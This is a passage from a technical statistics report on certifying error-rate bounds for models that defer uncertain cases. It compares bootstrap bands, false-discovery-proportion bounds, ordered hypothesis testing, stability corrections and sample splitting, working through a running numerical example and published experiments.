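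G(τ) imitates the estimation error at τ, measured in standard errors. We simulate G a few thousand times and record the largest G(τ) over all thresholds each time. The critical value q is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. The bound at each threshold is R̂ plus q standard errors.

A case kept at 20% coverage is also kept at 40%, and its ξᵢ is the same at both. The simulated errors are therefore correlated in the same way as the real ones. A union bound does not use this correlation.

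For a single threshold, q is 1.64. For the five thresholds of the running example, the normal approximation gives about 2.25, and a union bound would give 2.33. The difference is small because a useful score makes estimates at well-separated thresholds fairly independent. It is much larger for a dense set of thresholds. For all 801 ranks between 20% and 100% coverage together, q is about 2.8, while a union bound would give 3.8.

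Buja and Rolke, in *Calibration for Simultaneity*, measure the saving by the number of separate comparisons that would require the same correction under a union bound. In one of their examples, a band over 1,006 quantities needed a correction for only about 167 comparisons. The 801 thresholds here need a correction for about 18.

The last column below shows the resulting band.

| Coverage | Errors / kept cases | Exact bound, one preset threshold | Exact bounds, 1,000 thresholds | Multiplier band, all thresholds from 20% |
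|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 / 200 | 2.35% | 6.08% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 6 / 400 | 2.94% | 5.45% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 14 / 600 | 3.62% | 5.72% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 36 / 800 | 5.90% | 8.04% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 80 / 1,000 | 9.56% | 11.83% | 10.4% |

The band certifies 60% coverage with some margin, but the bound in its first row must be too low, because a bound that covers hundreds of thresholds should not be tighter than the exact bound for one. If the true risk at 20% coverage were 2%, about 9% of samples would contain at most one error among the 200 kept cases, and all of those samples would give a bound below 2%. The band would therefore fail at this threshold alone more often than the 5% allowed for all thresholds together. With no errors among the kept cases, the standard error and the bound are both zero.

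### Why the bootstrap is only approximate

The bootstrap treats the calibration sample as a stand-in for the population and the estimation errors as normal. Both approximations become accurate as the sample grows. van der Laan, Zhang and Gilbert (2021), in *Nonparametric estimation of the causal effect of a stochastic threshold-based intervention*, study a curve of the same form, the risk of disease among people whose antibody level is above a threshold, and apply their method to two dengue vaccine trials. The error in the estimated curve shrinks as 1/√n, so standard large-sample theory gives simultaneous bands as long as the share of people above the threshold is not too close to zero. For selective risk, that condition rules out very low coverage.

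Large-sample theory does not specify how large a sample must be. Buja and Rolke report an objection by the statistician Clive Loader, who called bootstrap methods "extremely unreliable" for simultaneous bands around fitted curves. A simultaneous band depends on rare errors at each point, and a resampled data set is least informative about those. Buja and Rolke reply that the simulation shows how rare the errors are, so a user can recognise when a band depends on errors too rare to estimate reliably. They agree that the approximation is inherent in the bootstrap. In the running example, a critical value of 2.8 corresponds to an error that should occur in roughly one sample in 400 at any given threshold. The normal curve has to be accurate that far into the tail, and it is not when only one error has been observed.

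As a safeguard, Sesia and Svetnik replace the estimated standard deviation with an upper confidence limit for it, which keeps it from collapsing to a tiny value by chance. They also set the bound to 1 at thresholds where the rule selects fewer than 15 patients, so that nobody can choose those thresholds. They considered an empirical Bernstein bound for those thresholds, but correcting it for the whole grid would make it useless.

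For a model that rarely errs, a minimum number of kept cases is the wrong safeguard, because the normal approximation depends on the number of errors. It fails at the 20% threshold even though that threshold keeps 200 cases, far more than 15. Requiring a minimum number of observed errors instead would exclude the best thresholds first, since they have the fewest errors. It is safer to reserve part of δ for exact bounds at a few strict thresholds, listed in advance, and to use the bootstrap only for the looser ones.

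### What ROC curves show about such bands

Bands for ROC curves have a longer history than bands for risk-coverage curves, and they are an easier test because they involve no ratio. Zhou's master's thesis at Uppsala University, *Uncertainty Quantification for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2025), compares bands made by resampling the calibration data with bands made by simulating uniform random numbers, as for Berk–Jones. The simulated bands are meant to contain the curve of a new test set, which also varies, so they must be wider than a band for the true curve alone.

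The resampled bands were consistently narrower than the simulated ones, and the difference shrank as the sample grew. Zhou attributes this difference to error in the calibration sample. Resampling starts from the observed curve and cannot account for that curve being too high or too low. The running example shows the same pattern, with the multiplier band looking best where there is the least data.

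Zhou derives a guarantee for the simulated bands that holds at any sample size, but in the thesis's experiments the bands contained new curves less often than guaranteed when samples were small and more often when samples were large. A theorem about a band therefore does not replace testing the implementation on synthetic data with a known curve, at the operator's sample size.

Zhou also applied the method to a neural network that analyzes electrocardiograms. Intervals computed separately for each threshold were much narrower than the simultaneous band and looked adequate because they covered the resampled curves. But they missed part of the test curve, around a false-positive rate of 39%. An operator who had picked a threshold there would have relied on a wrong interval and could not have seen the error in the plot.

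## Bounds on the errors in a particular batch of cases

The bounds so far concern selective risk, the long-run error rate among the cases the model keeps. An operator who runs the model on today's scans may care more about the share of wrong answers among the cases kept from that batch. Statisticians who work on multiple testing call this share the false discovery proportion.

In a small batch, the proportion of errors among the kept cases can be far from the selective risk. Suppose the operator knows that selective risk at 60% coverage is 2.3%. If the model keeps 60 cases from a batch of 100, the expected number of errors is 1.4, but about one such batch in 20 would have four or more, an error rate of at least 6.7%. A bound on selective risk can therefore be true even when the error rate in a particular batch exceeds the operator's limit.

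Many methods limit only the false discovery rate, which is the average of this proportion over repeated samples. Bai and Jin (2026) note in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that this average is close to the selective risk for large batches. Durand (2025) warns in *Fast confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* that an average can hide bad outcomes. He cites an example where the average is on target, but each data set yields either no discoveries or a proportion above the target.

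### Keeping a case as rejecting a hypothesis

For each case in the batch, take the hypothesis that the model's answer is wrong. Keeping the case amounts to rejecting that hypothesis, and a kept error is a false rejection. The evidence comes from the calibration errors:

p = (1 + number of calibration errors with higher confidence) / (n + 1).

A case gets a small p-value if few calibration errors had higher confidence than it did. In the running example, 14 calibration errors lie above the threshold for 60% coverage, so the least confident kept case has a p-value of at most 15/1,001, or 1.5%. The probability that a new case is both wrong and given a p-value of t or less is guaranteed to be at most t. The p-value is therefore close to the estimated joint error rate, here 1.4%, and is not the chance that this particular case's answer is wrong.

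In a batch of N cases, we expect at most N·t errors with p-values up to t. Dividing N·t by the number of kept cases gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion. For example, if t = 0.015 and 600 of 1,000 cases are kept, the estimate is 15/600, or 2.5%. The operator can count the kept cases, so a bound on this proportion needs no margin for coverage, unlike the population bands.

### Bounds for every set the operator might choose

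In multiple testing, the user usually sets an error limit and the method returns a list of discoveries. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, reversed this. The user picks any set of hypotheses, and the method returns an upper bound on the number of false discoveries in it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds for all possible sets hold at once. The user can therefore revise the choice as often as they like, as *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out.

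The method uses closed testing, a procedure from 1976:

1. For every group of cases, test at level δ whether the model is wrong on all of them.
2. Reject a group only if its own test and the tests of all larger groups containing it reject.
3. For the user's chosen set, find the largest subset that was not rejected. Its size is the bound.

The proof requires only one of these tests to be right, the test of the group T of all cases the model gets wrong. That test rejects with probability at most δ. If it does not reject, step 2 cannot reject any subset of T. The errors in the user's set are such a subset, so the bound is at least their number.

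Goeman and Solari give an example with three hypotheses, in which the tests reject every group except the second hypothesis alone and the third alone. For three answers from a model, this result would mean that the first is right and that at least one of the other two is right, although we can't tell which. A user who keeps all three can be confident that at most one is wrong.

A batch of 1,000 cases has about 10^301 groups, so the method needs shortcuts. Allowing any group to be chosen also reduces power. In an example from *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011), the method does well with a few dozen hypotheses but gets worse as their number grows into the hundreds. An operator who only moves a threshold does not need bounds for all those groups, because the sets they might keep are nested.

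### A bound along the curve

Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, derived bounds for nested sets. If the user sorts N cases by p-value and keeps those with p-values up to p, the number of false discoveries is at most

c · (1 + N·p), with c = ln(1/δ) / ln(1 + ln(1/δ)),

rounded down. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every cut-off at once. For δ = 5%, c is about 2.2. The price of a free choice of cut-off is therefore roughly a factor of 2.2 on the expected number of errors, plus a small constant.

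The idea of the proof is easiest to see for knockoffs, a method for finding which of many variables are related to an outcome. The method gives each variable an artificial copy as a control and computes a statistic comparing the two. For an irrelevant variable, the statistic is equally likely to be positive or negative. The user sorts the variables by the absolute value of the statistic and counts those with positive statistics as discoveries.

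1. Start with a fortune of 1 and go down the list, looking only at irrelevant variables.
2. Multiply the fortune by 1.95 for each positive sign, which is a false discovery, and by 0.05 for each negative sign. The two are equally likely and average 1, so the game is fair.
3. By Ville's maximal inequality, a 1939 result about such games, the fortune ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.
4. As long as it stays below 20, V false discoveries and M negative signs satisfy 1.95^V · 0.05^M < 20. Taking logarithms gives V < 4.5·(1 + M).

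The user can't tell which variables are irrelevant, but counting all the negative signs only makes the bound larger. The factor of 4.5 is larger than 2.2 because the number of negative signs is a noisy estimate.

Katsevich and Ramdas applied this to genetic data on half a million people in the UK Biobank. An earlier analysis had found 1,460 regions of the genome associated with platelet count, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the top 813 are genuine. A researcher could instead take the top 1,071, of which at most 20% are false, or the top 539, of which at most 5% are. For diabetes, the earlier analysis had made 50 discoveries, and none remained at the 10% limit. The knockoff bound is always at least four false discoveries, so no list shorter than 40 can meet that limit.

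### One calibration sample for the whole batch

The bound for sorted p-values requires the p-values of true hypotheses to be independent. In model deferral they are dependent, because every case in the batch is compared with the same calibration errors. If the calibration sample happens to contain too few confident errors, all the p-values will be too small.

Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, derived the exact joint distribution of such p-values when the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The n calibration scores divide the score range into n + 1 gaps. New cases fall into these gaps like draws from an urn that starts with one ball per gap, each a different colour. Each drawn ball is returned with another of the same colour, so a gap that already contains a new case is more likely to receive the next one. The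 distribution depends only on n and N, not on the model or score.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, calculated the effect on the variance. At a cut-off t that is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), their formula for the variance of the share of p-values up to t simplifies to

t(1 − t) · [ 1/N + (1 − 1/N)/(n + 2) ].

If the p-values were independent, only the 1/N term would remain. When the batch is as large as the calibration sample, the variance is about twice what it would be under independence. A larger batch shrinks the 1/N term but not the noise from the calibration sample.

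Katsevich and Ramdas tested their bounds on simulated correlated data, and the bound for sorted p-values held at correlations up to 0.6. But in their simulation the correlation was strongest between neighbouring tests and faded with distance, whereas a shared calibration sample affects the whole batch. According to an original calculation for the p-value above, which assumes that errors are rare, the same bound at δ = 5% fails somewhere on the curve about 8% of the time if the batch is as large as the calibration sample, and about 16% if the batch is very large.

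Valid replacements exist. Gazin and colleagues prove an inequality of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz type, with an effective sample size of nN/(n + N). For 1,000 calibration cases and a batch of 1,000, that is 500, and the margin at δ = 5% is 6.8 percentage points of the batch. They used it to bound the false discovery proportion when looking for unusual data points. Song and colleagues extended such bounds to selecting cases by an unknown outcome, which includes whether an answer is right, and replaced the constant margin with a simulated one:

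1. Draw n + N uniform random numbers, treat the first n as calibration scores, and compute p-values for the rest.
2. Record the largest excess of the share of p-values up to t over t itself, divided by √(t(1 − t)), for t between 1% and 99%.
3. Repeat this many times and use a high quantile of the results to draw an upper limit G(t).
4. At every cut-off, bound the false discovery proportion by N·G(t) divided by the number of kept cases.

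The guarantee holds for finite samples and any number of simulations. On about 30,000 pairs of drugs and biological targets, with δ = 10%, the bound held at all cut-offs in 92 of 100 runs. The range in step 2 would not suit an accurate classifier well, because the limit stays flat below t = 1%. In the running example, the p-values at 20% and 40% coverage are below that, at 0.2% and 0.7%. An operator could start the range lower, but would have to choose the start before seeing the data.

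The knockoff argument offers another bound, which is original and unpublished. Suppose the batch is as large as the calibration sample, and sort the errors from both by confidence. Each error is about equally likely to come from either sample, so batch errors can act as the positive signs and calibration errors as the negative ones. The match is very close when errors are rare, but it is not exact because the sample sizes are fixed. If the fortune grows by half at each batch error and halves at each calibration error, then with about 95% confidence the batch has fewer than 7.4 + 1.7k errors wherever the calibration sample has k. Other constants tighten the bound in other places, as Katsevich and Ramdas note for the knockoff bound.

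The table applies these bounds to a batch of 1,000, assuming it has the same coverages as the calibration sample.

| Coverage | Katsevich and Ramdas, as if independent | Gazin and colleagues' margin | Knockoff argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 14.4% |

The constant margin is again far too wide at strict thresholds. The knockoff argument guarantees an error rate of at most 5% at 20% and 40% coverage, but at 60% its bound is 31 errors in 600 kept cases, just over 5%.

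These bounds also apply to sets of cases that no threshold would produce. If a doctor pulls 50 of the 600 kept cases for review, the other 550 contain at most 31 errors, or 5.6%. If the doctor instead adds 10 deferred cases, the resulting 610 contain at most 41 errors. Durand describes the general method, called interpolation, which extends bounds on a few sets to every set.

### Post-hoc conformal selection

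*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) also lets the user choose after seeing the data, but with a weaker guarantee. Its method, post-hoc conformal selection, replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. For model deferral, the method would work as follows.

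1. Give each wrong calibration answer a weight that grows with its confidence, and each right one a weight near zero.
2. Give each batch case the weight it would have if its answer were wrong. Its e-value is this weight divided by the average weight of the calibration cases and the case itself.
3. Sort the batch by e-value. For the top k cases, report an estimated false discovery proportion of N/(k·E), where E is the smallest e-value among them, capped at 100%.
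4. Choose any k, for example the one that fills the day's quota with the lowest reported figure.

The ratio of the true proportion to the reported one is guaranteed to average at most 1 over calibration samples and batches. This is not a high-probability statement about a particular batch. In the proof, the true proportion is at most the reported one times W, the average of the e-values the batch would have if its labels were known. W is the same whichever set the user picks, and its expected value is 1, so the guarantee holds however the user chooses the set. But W can be well above 1 in a particular batch.

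The average reported proportion of errors can even be lower than the average true proportion when the ratio of true to reported averages 1. Suppose that half the time the method reports 1% and there are no errors, and half the time it reports 40% and the truth is 80%. The ratio averages 1, but the true proportion averages 40% and the reported one 20.5%. Zhu and Simeone say that the average reported proportion bounds the average true one only approximately, when the reports vary little.

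They do prove a high-probability result, but only in the limit. As the calibration sample and the batch both grow, the chance that the true proportion exceeds the reported one by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. Getting close to that limit may take very large samples with the weights they used on real data, which are the predicted odds raised to the 50th power. An error made with 99% confidence weighs about 10^52 times as much as one made with 90% confidence, so a single calibration case can dominate the average.

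For a finite sample, the proof gives a crude high-probability bound. Since W is never negative and averages 1, it exceeds 20 with probability at most 5%. Multiplying every reported figure by 20 therefore gives bounds that all hold at once with 95% confidence, but the operator would need a reported figure of 0.25% or less to meet a 5% budget.

Zhu and Simeone compared their method with a simultaneous bound of the kind that Gazin and colleagues and Song and colleagues developed, at 90% confidence. On student job placement records and space shuttle sensor readings, their method's figures were closer to the true proportion on average, while the simultaneous bound was much more conservative. In some individual runs, though, the true proportion was above their method's figure.

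## Rules fixed in advance: ordered testing and stability

The bounds so far are wider because they hold however the operator chooses a threshold after seeing the results. If the operator fixes the risk budget and the search procedure before seeing any labels, they can search a long list of thresholds using ordinary pointwise bounds.

### Testing in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the selective risk exceeds the budget, and rejecting it certifies the threshold. This lets them borrow methods from multiple testing, including one called fixed-sequence testing:

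1. Before seeing any labels, fix α, δ, a list of thresholds and an order, usually from strictest to loosest.
2. Test the first threshold at the full δ. With the exact binomial bound, it passes if the bound is at most α.
3. If it passes, test the next one, again at the full δ.
4. Stop at the first failure. Every threshold that passed before it is certified.

In the running example, the exact bounds at 20%, 40% and 60% coverage are 2.35%, 2.94% and 3.62%, so all three thresholds pass at a budget of 5%. The bound at 80% is 5.90%, so the search stops there and the operator can deploy the 60% threshold.

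The procedure doesn't divide δ by the number of thresholds, and the reason is short.

1. The operator chose the order without the labels, and the true curve doesn't depend on the sample. So one particular threshold is the first on the list whose true risk exceeds the budget. Call it τ*. If there is no such threshold, the search cannot make a false claim.
2. Every other unsafe threshold comes after τ*. To certify any of them, the search has to pass τ* first.
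3. Since τ* doesn't depend on the sample, its pointwise bound falls to α or below with probability at most δ.

The chance of any false certificate is therefore at most δ, regardless of the number of thresholds in the list, the shape of the curve, or how the tests depend on each other. A badly chosen order makes the search stop early but does not affect this guarantee.

For the useless score from earlier, whose true risk is just above 5% everywhere, scanning all five pointwise bounds produces a false certificate in 9.7% of samples. Stopping reduces this to 2.6%, because the ordered search produces a false certificate only if the 20% threshold passes.

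The proof requires the operator to fix the thresholds beforehand. If the thresholds are the observed scores, the position of the first unsafe one varies from sample to sample, and step 3 no longer follows. Taking the thresholds from an earlier unlabelled batch, as in the running example, avoids this problem.

### What a pass allows the operator to claim

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified thresholds are within budget at once. The operator may therefore use the same calibration data to choose any of them. If 40% coverage suits the staff rota better than 60%, the operator can deploy the certified threshold for 40% with the same guarantee.

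The ordered search guarantees only that selective risk is at most 5%, not that it is at most 3.62%, the pointwise bound at 60% coverage. Suppose the operator with the useless score had set a budget of 15%. All five thresholds would pass in nearly every sample, correctly, since their true risk is about 5%. But in 9.7% of samples, at least one of the five pointwise bounds would be below the true risk. The ordered search doesn't prevent this because it controls only the chance of accepting a threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget. An operator who wants to report a figure below the budget after choosing freely among the five thresholds needs a simultaneous band, which gives 4.20%.

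Changing the budget afterwards also voids the guarantee, because the first unsafe threshold can differ between budgets, and each such threshold has its own chance of falsely passing. The operator could plan for budgets of both 5% and 6% by splitting δ equally between them. The bound at 80% coverage would then be about 6.2%, which is above 6%, so the operator would gain nothing from the looser budget.

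With a list of five thresholds, these restrictions bring no benefit in the running example, because the union bound also certifies 60% coverage. They help with long lists. With 1,000 thresholds, the union bound certified none of the five, while ordered testing still requires only a pointwise bound of 5% at each threshold, though every earlier threshold must meet it too.

### How an early failure ends the search

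The strictest thresholds usually have the lowest risk, but they keep the fewest cases. Suppose the 200 most confident cases had contained five errors instead of one, with the counts at the other thresholds unchanged. With 200 cases, the exact bound meets a 5% risk budget only if there are four errors or fewer, so the search would have stopped at the first threshold and certified nothing. A union bound over the five thresholds would still have certified 40% and 60% coverage.

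The starting point therefore matters a great deal. A search that starts with 59 kept cases passes its first test only if there are no errors. If the true risk were 0.5%, a tenth of the budget, it would fail that test about 26% of the time. Starting with 200 kept cases cuts that to less than 0.4%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to start the search from several places on the list and divide δ by the number of starting points instead of the number of thresholds. The second is a more flexible scheme, developed by Bretz and colleagues, in which a threshold's share of δ moves to other thresholds once it passes. The operator decides beforehand how to split δ and where each share moves. In the running example, they could assign 2.5% to the 20% threshold and 2.5% to the 60% threshold, with each share moving to the next looser threshold. If the two strictest thresholds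 pass, the 60% threshold is tested at the full 5% and passes. If the strictest one fails by bad luck, the 60% threshold is still tested at its own 2.5%, which gives a bound of about 3.9%, and it still passes.

The choice of test can also cause an early failure. To cover general losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues give each case a loss of 1 if the model keeps it and is wrong, 0 if it keeps it and is right, and α if it defers it. The mean loss is then at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. They compute a p-value from all n cases by combining Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities. In the running example, the p-value is about 29% at 20% coverage, 6% at 40% and 3% at 60%. Only the last is below δ, so a search that starts at the strictest threshold certifies nothing. At 20% coverage, the 800 deferred cases alone add 4 percentage points to the mean loss, and 1,000 cases are too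 few to distinguish 4% from 5% reliably. For right-or-wrong answers, the exact bound on the kept cases avoids this problem.

This matters less with large samples. When Angelopoulos and colleagues ran fixed-sequence testing on ImageNet with 30,000 calibration images, a budget of 15% and a δ of 10%, it came close to using the whole budget. They also tried a simultaneous band of their own design, which was looser than even the union bound. They expected this because a band has to hold over a continuous range and ignores the structure that an ordered search exploits. But this result covers only one general-purpose band, and in the running example the Berk–Jones band was tighter than exact bounds over 1,000 thresholds.

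### Why the joint error rate is easier

Some guarantees that look like bounds on selective risk actually limit the joint error rate, which is a much easier target for a search.

As the threshold loosens, the number of kept errors k can only grow while the number of calibration cases n stays the same, so the exact upper bound on the joint error rate never falls. Once one threshold fails, every looser one fails too, so a free scan for the loosest passing threshold gives the same answer as a search that stops at the first failure. For a single preset budget, pointwise bounds are enough, and the operator doesn't need a list of thresholds. Strict thresholds are also safe, because the joint error rate there is close to zero and the estimate uses all n cases.

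None of this holds for selective risk, whose bound can rise above the budget, fall below it and rise again. A free scan and an ordered search can then give different results, and only the ordered search has the guarantee.

A limit on the joint error rate is also looser than the same limit on selective risk. In the running example, a 5% limit on the joint error rate lets us certify 80% coverage, because the exact bound on 36 errors in 1,000 cases is about 4.7%. But at 80% coverage, a joint error rate of 5% allows a selective risk of 6.25%.

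This matters when reading Basu's comparison of bounds, in which ordered testing raised the guaranteed coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%. Basu studied a digital assistant that serves a stored response instead of calling a large language model when a small classifier is confident enough about what the user wants. The controlled quantity is the share of all requests that get a stored response for the wrong intent, so it is a joint error rate. On MASSIVE, a benchmark of assistant requests, Basu used 549 calibration cases and 100 thresholds, with the error budget and δ both set to 10%. With Hoeffding's inequality, dropping the union bound cut the margin from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points.

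The 20-point gain in coverage comes from dropping a correction that is unnecessary for a monotone target, so it can't be used to estimate how much ordered testing gains for selective risk. The gain also depends on the inequality. Ordered testing reached 100% coverage with the exact binomial bound, but the comparison doesn't include a union-bound version of that bound.

The two targets differ greatly at low coverage. On NyayaBench v2, a harder benchmark with 134 calibration cases, the best methods reached 18.5% coverage at a budget of 10%. At that coverage, a joint error rate of 10% would allow more than half of the served responses to be wrong.

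For an operator who does want to limit the joint error rate, ordered testing needs less calibration data than the union bound. When Basu drew smaller calibration samples from MASSIVE, ordered testing guaranteed an average of 62.1% coverage with 150 cases, while the union bound guaranteed no coverage until the sample reached 400.

### Four ways to select cancer patients

Sesia and Svetnik compared ordered testing with its alternatives on a target that behaves like selective risk, requiring that at most 10% of the selected patients have an adverse event within a given time. They used the records of 7,000 people with advanced lung cancer, but simulated the event times from a model fitted to the real ones so that they could check every method against the truth. Each of 100 runs used 5,000 patients for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

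Three of the methods use upper bounds on the event rate with δ = 10%. The first scans pointwise bounds freely, the second uses a simultaneous band from the multiplier bootstrap, and the third tests in order. The ordered search splits δ equally between two paths. One starts at a predicted survival probability of 90%, where a well-calibrated model should be safe, and the other starts at 95% in case the model isn't safe at 90%.

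The fourth method limits the false discovery rate. It computes a p-value for each new patient by comparing them with the calibration patients who had the event. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects as many patients as possible while keeping the estimated share of events among them within 10%. The method needs no δ, but its guarantee holds only on average.

The table shows the average number of patients selected out of 1,000 for events within two and three months. The "over target" columns give the estimated chance that the true event rate exceeds 10% when a method selects anyone.

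| Method | Selected, 2 months | Over target, 2 months | Selected, 3 months | Over target, 3 months | Selected, 2 months, 100 calibration patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scan | 704 | 14% | 303 | 19% | 425 |
| Simultaneous band | 548 | 4% | 72 | 0% | 267 |
| Ordered testing | 601 | 5% | 126 | 6% | 182 |
| False discovery rate | 760 | 29% | 348 | 55% | 603 |

With perfect knowledge of each patient's risk, a doctor could have selected 840 patients at two months and 538 at three. Ordered testing came closer to these numbers than the band did, and both stayed within the promised failure probability, while the pointwise scan did not. The band did better in the last column, with only 100 calibration patients. Ordered testing selected anyone in 29% of those runs, compared with 53% for the band, because one noisy estimate near the start is enough to stop it.

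Results with the real event times were similar. Some patients' follow-up ended before it was clear whether they had an event, so the event rates are known only to within a range. At three months, with one survival model, the false discovery rate method selected 570 patients, the pointwise scan 446, ordered testing 346 and the band 195. At six months, with a different model, the band selected 16 patients on average and ordered testing selected none.

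The false discovery rate method exceeded the target in more than half of the three-month runs that selected anyone. This doesn't violate its guarantee, because the event rate in those runs averaged 9.8%. Durand raised the problem that empty selections lower the average and hide bad ones. To avoid this, Sesia and Svetnik have the method select nobody if its estimated chance of selecting anyone is below 90%. They recommend the high-probability methods when few selections are likely.

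With δ set to 50%, ordered testing selects 755 patients at two months, about as many as the false discovery rate method. But the claim is then very weak, because it does not limit the event rate in up to half of samples.

### Guarantees on average from stability

For selective risk too, some methods limit an average over calibration samples. Angelopoulos studies the simplest rule, which picks the loosest threshold where the raw error rate is within budget. This naive rule often exceeded the budget in Zhou and Wang's tests, but it can still do well on average if it is stable, meaning that removing one case from the sample barely changes the result.

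The argument shifts the loss from the first section so that a deferred case has a loss of α, then compares the rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the future case.

1. Put the n calibration cases and the future case together, and let the imaginary rule choose a threshold from all n + 1. By construction, the average loss of those cases at that threshold is at most α.
2. The real rule sees only n of them. Since the cases are exchangeable, any of the n + 1 could equally well have been the future one. The expected loss on the future case therefore equals the average loss when each case in turn is left out and then judged by the threshold chosen without it.
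3. If leaving a case out raises the average loss by at most β, the expected loss on the future case is at most α + β. Running the rule with a budget of α − β brings it back to α.

For selective classification, let K be the largest number of places that the chosen threshold moves along the ranked list when one case is left out. Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

K is small if the running error rate crosses the budget steeply and then stays away from it. K is large if the error rate stays close to the budget, because adding or removing one case can then move the threshold a long way. Scanning pointwise bounds also weakens the guarantee most on curves of this second kind.

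On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy among kept images was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. Learn then Test kept fewer images and its results varied more, partly because it gives a high-probability guarantee and perhaps partly because its p-value is weak at strict thresholds when the sample is this small.

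The corrected rule has two limitations. First, β is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and nobody has proved that the estimate is large enough. Second, β measures the excess in the loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that it has to be divided by the average coverage to give the excess in selective risk, a step that Angelopoulos's stated accuracy bound leaves out. An excess of 0.6 points in the loss is 1 point of selective risk at 60% coverage and 3 points at 20%.

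### A scan that can break its promise

Another method claimed to control the average without any estimate of stability. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, short for Linear Expectation Constraints, scan every observed score and take the loosest threshold where

k + 1 ≤ α · m.

The rule adds one imaginary error to the count and compares the resulting error rate with the budget. In the running example, it accepts the 80% threshold because 37/800 is 4.6%. By their theorem, if cases are exchangeable, a future answer the model keeps is wrong with probability at most α, averaged over calibration samples. In their experiments on four question-answering benchmarks, the error rate among kept answers stayed within budget, and the rule kept more answers than methods based on confidence bounds.

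The theorem is false. The stability paper, which shares three authors with the paper that states the theorem, reports an exact counterexample with independent cases. A simple example, original to this report, reproduces the failure with a useless score. Suppose every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever its score, and the budget is 5%. The rule needs only 20 error-free cases at the top of the list to accept a threshold, and this happens in about 12% of samples. Any future answer it then keeps has a 10% chance of being wrong, twice the budget, because the score is unrelated to the errors.

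No better scan could fix this example, because every threshold is unsafe and any rule that ever keeps a case has an average selective risk of 10%. A guarantee with a failure probability can still hold, since it allows a false certificate in a share δ of samples. A guarantee on the average selective risk of kept cases does not allow this, so it needs some assurance that a safe threshold exists.

The repair in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* starts from such a threshold, called the anchor. It must be safe by a known margin η, in the sense that

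φ₀ · (α − R₀) ≥ η,

where φ₀ and R₀ are the anchor's coverage and selective risk. An anchor that keeps very few cases has a small margin even if it makes no errors. The rule then looks at the anchor and at most h observed scores beyond it, and takes the loosest where k ≤ α · m. If none qualifies, it defers everything.

The simpler of the two proofs weighs a gain against a loss. Whenever the rule keeps anything, it keeps all the cases above the anchor, and these contribute at most −η to the average of kept × (error − α). A future case lands among the next h places on the list with probability at most h/(n + 1), and costs at most 1 − α if it does. The average selective risk is therefore within budget if

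(1 − α) · h ≤ (n + 1) · η · (1 − q),

where q is an upper limit on the chance that the anchor itself fails the check on the calibration sample.

This allows very little movement. If the anchor is the 60% threshold in the running example, and its true selective risk is known to be 2.3%, the margin is 0.6 × (5% − 2.3%), or 1.62 points, and q is about 3%. The largest permitted h is then 16, so the rule can extend coverage from 60% to about 61.6%, while the unrestricted scan went to 80%.

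In practice, the operator doesn't know the margin and has to certify it on separate data, which brings back a failure probability. With another 1,000 labelled cases and the same error counts, the certified margin at δ = 5% is less than 0.01 points, even with a single candidate for the anchor, so the permitted h is zero and the search can't leave the anchor. In experiments on three question-answering benchmarks, Wang and colleagues obtained useful gains beyond the anchor but found the method conservative where the margin was small.

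## Sample splitting: choose on one part, certify on the other

Ordered testing ties the operator to a search planned in advance. Sample splitting lets them search freely, but it uses up labelled cases.

1. Divide the calibration sample at random into a choosing part and a certifying part, and keep the labels of the certifying part hidden.
2. Draw the risk-coverage curve on the choosing part and pick a threshold by any means.
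3. Freeze the threshold, together with the model and the confidence score.
4. Reveal the hidden labels, count the kept cases and errors at that one threshold, and compute the exact pointwise bound at the full δ.

In the running example, each half has 500 cases. Suppose the operator chooses 60% coverage, and the certifying half has 7 errors in 300 kept cases, the same rate as in the full sample. The bound is 4.34%, so the threshold is certified at a budget of 5%.

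### Why any choice is allowed

The proof takes two steps.

1. Once we know the choosing part, the chosen threshold is a fixed number. The certifying cases are independent of it, so the pointwise bound fails with probability at most δ.
2. This is true for every possible choosing part, so it is also true on average over them.

The guarantee does not require a list of thresholds. The operator can compare ten confidence scores on the choosing part, train a new one, switch models, or read the errors one by one and choose by intuition. The operator can also set δ after seeing the choosing part. A band over the thresholds of one score covers none of these choices. Yu and Liu rely on the same independence between the choosing and certifying parts, and use a third part of the data to train the model.

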